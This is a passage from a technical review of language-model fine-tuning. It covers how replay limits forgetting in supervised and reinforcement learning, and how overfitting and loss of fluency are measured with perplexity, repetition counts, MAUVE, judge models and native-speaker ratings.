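| Before fine-tuning | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned without synthetic replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned with synthetic replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay restored most of the lost instruction-following ability but none of the lost mathematical ability. The replay data consisted of the model's own responses to chat and instruction prompts, which may have included too little mathematics to preserve that ability. Drayson cautions that other training settings also changed between these runs, so replay may not account for all of the differences.

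### Replaying successes in reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning can make a model forget even when the prompts stay the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* studies a method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every response is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the prompt provides no training signal. A policy that loses a solution may therefore never sample it again, and without those samples, reinforcement learning can't restore it.

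The proposed remedy is to store correct responses and add an SFT loss on them, with a weight of 0.1. Replay favours prompts on which the policy has recently performed poorly. After a prompt is replayed, its priority drops to zero and recovers gradually over the next epoch, so that a few hard prompts don't dominate.

The paper measures forgetting by comparing each prompt's final success rate with its best rate at any checkpoint. Suppose a policy initially solves a problem in 20% of attempts, reaches 90% during training and finishes at 60%. It has gained 40 points overall but lost 30 from its peak. Random variation between checkpoints can make such losses look larger than they are.

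The table shows results without and with replay. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the estimated chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds:

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 93.4 → 96.6 | 98.0 → 100.0 | 5.7 → 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
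| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.1 → 25.5 | 54.0 → 62.7 | 9.6 → 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0 → 65.2 | 70.3 → 83.7 | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.7 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 83.5 | 6.3 → 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

Replay's clearest benefit was that policies could still solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. The effect on single attempts was smaller in most settings, and Llama's coding score fell by 0.9 points. In all six mathematics and coding runs, prompts also reached a lower average peak with replay, so replay reduced forgetting partly because the policies had learned less. Letter arithmetic was the exception on unrecovered loss, because the policy without replay stopped improving early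 and had little to forget.

Replay reduced accuracy more in the paper's SFT experiments, lowering pass@1 by 0.8 to 2.6 points in three of six settings. The replay weight of 1, ten times the weight used in reinforcement learning, may have favoured old solutions too strongly.

A KL penalty did not reliably substitute for replay. On mathematics, at two high learning rates, reinforcement learning remained stable with replay but collapsed without it, and the KL penalty didn't consistently prevent the collapse. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, so it can't specifically protect solutions the policy learns later. On coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the KL penalty preserved most of that ability.

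These experiments measured correct answers rather than fluency. The Qwen models sometimes wrote nonsense after their final answer, and for three of the four tasks the researchers cut any text after the answer before scoring. The scores would not show if replay had reduced this problem or made it worse.

Another limitation is that a developer has to include replay in every later training run. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead try to prepare a policy for later fine-tuning by someone who takes no precautions. They maximise the lowest average reward among policies within a certain KL divergence of the current one. In practice, their objective replaces the average reward with

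$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

which penalises occasional bad responses. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a policy that earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 otherwise scores only 0.45, while one that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. After training on mathematics and then code, their model had 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than one that had started with the standard method. This approach could complement replay, but it has to begin before the fine-tuning that causes the forgetting.

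## Measuring overfitting and loss of fluency

Most tests of replay scored whether answers were correct, which reveals little about how well the answers read. A proper test of a remedy must show whether the policy has overfitted its training pairs and whether the text it generates has become less fluent. Every available measure can mislead, and several are least reliable on the kinds of text that synthetic data tends to produce.

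### Preference accuracy and probability curves

The simplest check for overfitting compares preference accuracy on training pairs and held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs with $h$ above zero, where training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response. If accuracy reaches 95% on training pairs but stalls at 65% on held-out pairs, the policy has memorised much of what separates chosen from rejected responses in the training pairs. The held-out pairs need prompts that don't appear in the training set, because many datasets use the same response in several pairs.

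A small gap doesn't rule out overfitting. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, its stock phrases predict the label just as well in held-out pairs, so a policy that has only learned GPT-4o's style scores well on both sets. Testing on pairs in which one model wrote both responses would reveal this. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of $h$, so it can stay level while the policy becomes far too confident. Pairs with identical responses can't test the policy at all, because $h$ is always zero for them. Yang and colleagues show one such pair from UltraFeedback in their work on DPO-Shift, where both responses are the single word "Female".

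Training logs usually include the reward margin, $\beta h$, as well. In an invented case of likelihood displacement, it grows while both responses become less likely. The example borrows its starting point from the small network of Yan and colleagues, where chosen and rejected responses each began with a probability of 0.12, and sets $\beta$ to 0.1:

| Checkpoint | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Reward margin | DPO loss |
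|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.489 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.406 |

The margin and the loss improve at every checkpoint, and accuracy on this pair is perfect from checkpoint 1 onwards. Only the separate probabilities show that the chosen response was most likely at checkpoint 1 and then lost most of its probability.

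Developers can plot the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, ideally for held-out pairs too. Yang and colleagues found that both averages fell on test data after DPO, although the probabilities of some responses rose. A histogram at each checkpoint would show this variation, which the averages don't. Neither plot shows which other responses became more likely, so developers also have to sample from the policy.

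### Distance from the reference model and independent judges

The KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the policy has moved. The usual estimate averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over sampled tokens, so it can be negative for a small batch, although the true divergence never is. For example, suppose the policy gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true divergence is 0.02, but sampling only the first token gives an estimate of −0.18, and sampling only the second gives 0.22.

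Samuel and colleagues avoid most of this noise by comparing the models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. In the example, this gives 0.02 whichever token is sampled. The models compute these probabilities anyway, so the better estimate takes almost no extra computation.

Even an exact divergence doesn't show whether a change was good. Learning a required format and falling into a repetitive loop can produce the same value. The divergence also adds up over tokens, so longer responses tend to have a higher total. Some kinds of forgetting barely increase it. If the policy stops writing a type of response that made up 10% of the reference model's output, and the relative proportions of the others stay the same, the divergence is only about 0.1.

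A policy can also overfit the judge that labelled its pairs. To detect this, a developer can score new responses with both the training judge and a judge not used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

The two judges need to be as unrelated as possible. GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval 2 normally uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, so many of the win rates in this field come from a model closely related to the one that labelled the data. Even judges from different developers may share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that covers grammar and translation, compared three judge models with three human annotators on 300 items. The judges' scores correlated with one another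 at about 0.83, but a single judge's scores correlated with a single annotator's at only about 0.65.

### Perplexity, repetition and diversity

Perplexity under a separate language model is a common automatic measure of fluency. Ungrammatical text usually contains improbable tokens, which raise its perplexity. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. After the squeezing effect described earlier, a policy's perplexity may therefore improve as its writing gets worse.

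He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, made meaningless text by randomly joining the most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles. Under GPT-2 Large, genuine passages had a perplexity of 25.6, compared with 18.2 for strings built from the 100 most common sequences and 4.5 for strings built from the top ten.

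Comparing a policy's perplexity with that of human text, instead of looking for the lowest value, catches this case but not others. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed an adversarial generator that chose the first 15% of each text's tokens at random, then picked the rest to bring the overall perplexity close to that of human writing. Its perplexity differed from that of human writing by only 0.05, compared with 1.5 for the best ordinary sampling method for GPT-2.

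A model may also assign lower perplexity to text from models related to it. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes and scored their text with several evaluators. GPT-2 Small assigned a lower perplexity to the small model's text (21.1) than to the large model's (24.4). OPT 2.7B, an unrelated model, reversed the order, assigning 24.2 to the small model's text and 17.2 to the large model's. The reference model and models related to it are therefore poor choices for measuring a policy's fluency.

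Counting repeated phrases is a more direct check for loops. A common measure is the share of $n$-word sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

In "the model is good and the model is fast", two of the eight two-word sequences are repeats, so rep-2 is 25%. No four-word sequence repeats, so rep-4 is zero. This measure identified the meaningless strings that had scored well on perplexity. Rep-4 was 54% for the strings built from the top ten sequences and 2% for genuine passages.

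Distinct-$n$ and Self-BLEU measure diversity. Distinct-$n$ is the number of different $n$-grams divided by the total number. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's responses overlap with one another, so it can reveal stock phrases that appear only once in each response, which rep-$n$ misses. But random words score very well on all these measures, and a recipe or table may repeat phrases for good reason. Longer responses also tend to repeat more, so comparisons should use texts of similar length.

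Pillutla and colleagues compared several measures with human judgements of how human-like text seemed, using eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.81 for perplexity, 0.74 for distinct-4, 0.60 for Self-BLEU and −0.17 for repetition. The eight combinations left out greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and was known to produce loops, so there was probably little severe repetition to find. Counting repetition works better for detecting severe repetition than for ranking models that all write reasonably well.

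Diversity metrics are also poor measures of fluency. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026), six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. In Estonian, GPT-4.1 mini and Mixtral 8x7B had almost identical lexical diversity (0.81 and 0.80), but a judge model rated their fluency at 2.35 and 1.17 out of 3. Across the six models, Self-BLEU ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 in Estonian and from 0.22 to 0.35 in Hungarian. The languages form words differently, so these scores can't be used to tell which language a model writes better.

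### MAUVE

MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Pillutla and colleagues compute it in five steps:

1. Collect texts by people and texts by the model, usually several thousand of each.
2. Run every text through another language model, GPT-2 by default, and keep the vector that represents its last token.
3. Group all the vectors into clusters, 500 by default in the original paper.
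4. Count what share of the human texts, $P$, and of the model's texts, $Q$, falls into each cluster.
5. Compare both distributions with mixtures of the two, plot the results as a curve, and measure the area under it.

With a mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, each point on the curve has the coordinates

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

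where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The first coordinate falls when the model often writes text that people rarely write. The second falls when the model fails to produce kinds of text that people do write. Mixtures are necessary because the KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ themselves would be infinite if one of them left a cluster empty.

Suppose there are two clusters, each containing half of the human texts, and 90% of the model's texts are in the first. An equal mixture of the two distributions has 70% in the first cluster and 30% in the second, and the corresponding point is (0.56, 0.65). If the two distributions matched, every point would be (1, 1) and MAUVE would be 1.

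In Pillutla and colleagues' tests, MAUVE was 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.06 for the adversarial text and 0.94 for the best sampling method. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.95, the highest of the measures they compared. MAUVE can therefore detect a severe collapse into repetition across many responses.

It is much less reliable for small or local faults. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens and recalculated the score:

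| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

The default version of MAUVE uses GPT-2's vector for the last token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text, so the metric largely misses nonsense earlier in the passage. A version based on RoBERTa, another language model, detected nonsense anywhere in the passage but still failed to penalise passages whose sentences were in the wrong order. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. MAUVE could therefore easily miss a few unidiomatic phrases in otherwise sound text.

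According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the statistical error is at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, for $k$ clusters and $n$ texts. Halving this bound with the same number of clusters requires four times as many texts.

A low MAUVE score doesn't necessarily mean that text is disfluent, either. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, use MAUVE on a scale of 0 to 100 in ALCE, a benchmark that includes the ASQA dataset. They label it "fluency" but treat it mainly as a sanity check, because it is sensitive to length and style. On ASQA, copying the top Wikipedia passage as the answer scored 20.8, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT's answers. The passages were presumably fluent, since people wrote them, but they were much longer than typical human answers. Using only the first two sentences of each passage raised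 the score to 67.2.

Changing the prompt can have a large effect on MAUVE without any training. ChatGPT's MAUVE score on ASQA was 74.5 with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.9 with one and 66.6 with two. This 7.9-point drop is larger than the 4.4-point drop in the citation study by Li and colleagues, so a change in length or style could account for their result.

Researchers still report MAUVE as a measure of fluency. *FineRef* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in answers with citations, does this and gives GPT-4 a score of 38.4 on ELI5 and ChatGPT 57.2. GPT-4 is unlikely to have written much less fluent English than ChatGPT, so the gap probably comes from a difference in style or length.

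### Judge models and length control

Judge models can assess a response as a whole, but they often favour longer ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then uses it to estimate the preference while controlling for length.

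Suppose the regression attributes 0.2 of the log-odds to the model's quality and 0.6 to its longer answers. Setting the length term to zero lowers the predicted win rate from 69% to 55%. This correction raised the rank correlation between models' scores on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, from 0.93 to 0.98.

That correlation comes from a leaderboard of very different models, so it may be lower for two checkpoints of the same policy. The correction also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for headings or for phrases typical of the judge's own writing. If a longer answer is better because it contains more useful detail, the correction may remove some of that advantage.

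A judge's bias towards translated text is especially serious when the training data contains translations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested GPT-4o on 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. Each pair contained a text written by a person and a version of it that had been machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the pairs where it picked the same text both times. They measured bias as the percentage of these pairs in which it picked the machine-translated version. For example, if GPT-4o was consistent on 150 of the 200 pairs and picked the machine-translated version in 60 of those, the bias would be 40%.

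GPT-4o's bias toward translationese was small in languages with plenty of training text and much larger in those with little. It tended to prefer versions whose internal representations were closer to English, and versions that a model could predict more easily from an English translation. These are correlations, so they don't establish what causes the bias. But they suggest that a judge could reward a policy for translationese in the languages where developers depend most on translated data.

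Research on judges' reliability in different languages gives mixed results. In *M-GATE*, averaging across the three judges and across the three annotators raised the correlation between judges and annotators to 0.78, with almost no difference between languages with more and less training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews less encouraging results. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In one set of Indian-language comparisons, the average kappa between people and judge models was 0.49 for choosing between two responses and 0.31 for scoring responses singly. Agreement was particularly low in Bengali. Averaging several judges can reduce random errors, but it can't remove a bias they share.

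Chung and Freienthal tested whether a judge ranks models in the same order across languages. Fluency rankings were fairly stable, but coherence rankings were almost uncorrelated between Estonian and Hungarian. The best models' coherence scores were close to the maximum, so small differences could have reordered them. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake in every language, and the study had human ratings only for Estonian. Chung and Freienthal recommend having experts label about 100 examples in the target language before relying on a judge.

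A judge model that gives consistent ratings isn't necessarily accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two judge models with nine human annotators on 300 responses. The annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among the annotators is unlikely to explain large differences between their ratings and the judges'.

### Native speakers and a trained fluency scorer

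The most direct test of fluency is to have native speakers compare answers, but their instructions need to separate fluency from other qualities. Samuel and colleagues told their five readers to ignore accuracy, completeness, creativity and length. The guidelines listed faults such as wrong word order, misused prepositions and literal translations from English. Under these guidelines, an answer even partly in another language counted as less fluent than a Norwegian one. The readers first practised on ten examples and discussed their disagreements.

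At 236 Norwegian kroner an hour, the main round of ratings would have cost about 18,000 to 24,000 kroner in wages. Human rating is affordable for a final comparison but too slow to use on every checkpoint.

People also disagree about fluency. When three native speakers rated 100 Estonian dialogues for Chung and Freienthal, their agreement on fluency was low (kappa = 0.32). They said the dialogues made sense but were too formal and contained expressions that seemed translated from English. Choosing between two responses may be easier than scoring each one, although readers will still disagree about small differences.

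To test more models than people could read, Samuel and colleagues trained an automatic fluency scorer. They added a single numerical output to NorMistral 11B and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the better text in each pair higher. The pairs came from two sources:

- **Learners' essays.** The rejected text was a sentence with mistakes by someone learning Norwegian, and the chosen text was its corrected version. These pairs mainly teach grammar.
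- **Back-translation.** The chosen text was a sentence from an existing Norwegian collection. One translation system turned it into English, another translated it back, and the result became the rejected text. These pairs teach the scorer to recognise translationese and poor word choices.

The researchers then compared the scorer with the native speakers. When the speakers' consensus was that one response was more fluent, the scorer picked the same response 85.5% of the time. Individual speakers matched the consensus 83.2% of the time, excluding ties. That figure may be slightly too high, because each speaker's own vote presumably counted towards the consensus.

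These figures don't show that the scorer is as good as a native speaker at close comparisons, because two-thirds of the pairs included a response from Mistral Nemo, which readers usually found less fluent. Judging from the win rates, a rule that always ranked the on-policy model first, the translated SFT model second and Mistral Nemo last would have matched the readers in roughly 86% of cases with a clear winner. The scorer had no information about which model wrote each response, so its agreement is still useful evidence. A better test would report agreement separately for pairs comparing the two Norwegian models, whose responses were much harder to tell apart.

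The scorer might also fail to penalise the repetitive loops that preference optimisation can cause, because its training pairs contained learners' mistakes and translation errors but no deliberately repetitive text. It shares a base model with the two Norwegian policies, so its scores could be biased towards them, as GPT-2's were towards related models. Responses in English get lower scores even if the English is perfect. Checking the language before scoring would separate these responses from disfluent Norwegian.

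### Why task scores can rise as fluency falls

Many task scores depend on little or none of the text a model writes. A multiple-choice test may check a single letter, or compare the probabilities of four fixed answers without having the model generate any text. For ASQA, ALCE checks whether the expected short answers appear somewhere in the response. If the expected answer is "1776", a response that repeats "1776" fifty times gets full credit on this check.

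Citation scores are equally narrow. ALCE uses a separate model to check whether the cited passages support each sentence, so a clumsy sentence can still get a perfect score. Copying the top passage and citing it scored 99.4 for both citation recall and precision. Copying only its first two sentences still scored 98.7, but correctness fell to 18.9. ChatGPT scored 40.4 for correctness.

Truncating responses before scoring can hide further damage. ALCE discards everything after a line break, and it calculates MAUVE from only the first 100 words because longer texts gave unstable results. If a response begins well but later starts repeating itself, the repetition could be cut before scoring.

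Preference optimisation can widen the gap between task scores and fluency. Suppose the chosen response has correct citations but awkward phrasing, while the rejected one reads well but cites the wrong passage. Training makes both the correct citations and the awkward phrasing more probable. The citation score rises, but it doesn't measure the loss of fluency.

### A controlled test of a remedy

Testing whether replay protects a policy from mismatched data requires changing the source of the pairs and the use of replay independently. That gives four versions of the training run. The fluency scores here are invented:

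| Source of preference pairs | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Other models or programs | 80 | 88 |
| The starting policy | 90 | 91 |

Replay adds eight points with off-policy pairs but only one point with pairs sampled from the policy itself, which suggests that it helps mainly with the mismatch between the pairs and the policy. If it added eight points in both cases, it would be correcting something else, such as the DPO loss's lack of a finite target.

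The two datasets should have the same prompts, the same number of pairs and labels of similar accuracy from the same judge. The policy's own pairs should come from a single round of sampling before training. Otherwise, the two datasets would differ in how often they changed during training as well as in which model generated them.

Every version should make the same number of updates on preference pairs. Since replay also adds supervised training, a fifth run should continue SFT on the replayed examples alone for the same number of updates. If that run becomes more fluent than the starting model, extra SFT may explain part of replay's benefit. Replay can also change the size of the preference updates, as may have happened in the speech experiment by Chen and colleagues. The runs without replay therefore need to be repeated at several learning rates.

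Each version also needs to be trained with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. Gao and colleagues ran most models with three seeds, but they trained none of those models, so the seeds changed the examples in the prompt and the sampled answers. Seeds of that kind don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

Suppose fluency varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. With three seeds per version, the difference between replay's two effects has a standard error of 2.3 points. The seven-point difference in the table would be about three standard errors from zero. Detecting a three-point difference with even modest confidence would take about seven seeds per version.

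Comparing only the final models could still give the wrong answer, because replay may slow learning. Another invented example shows the problem:

| Training | Updates | Gain in task score | Change in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without replay | 180 | +5 | −3 |
| Without replay | 300 | +8 | −6 |
| With replay | 300 | +5 | −3 |

After 300 updates, replay appears to halve the loss of fluency. But stopping the run without replay at 180 updates gives the same gain in task score and the same loss of fluency, so replay did no better than early stopping. Researchers therefore need to save frequent checkpoints and compare those with equal task gains. If one version never reaches the chosen gain, they should report that too.

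Matching checkpoints by KL divergence instead tests whether replay leads to a better policy for the same amount of movement. Researchers should measure the divergence on the same held-out prompts in every run. They should choose the matching points before seeing any fluency results, since picking them afterwards would make it easy to find a favourable comparison.

Native speakers could then compare responses from the matched checkpoints without knowing which run produced them. With 100 prompts and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of five points, which is too large to detect a modest effect. With 400 prompts, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

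An automatic scorer could evaluate the remaining checkpoints if its judgements first matched those of native speakers on about 100 examples from these runs. The researchers could also damage good responses with loops, missing endings and literal translations to find out which faults the scorer misses.
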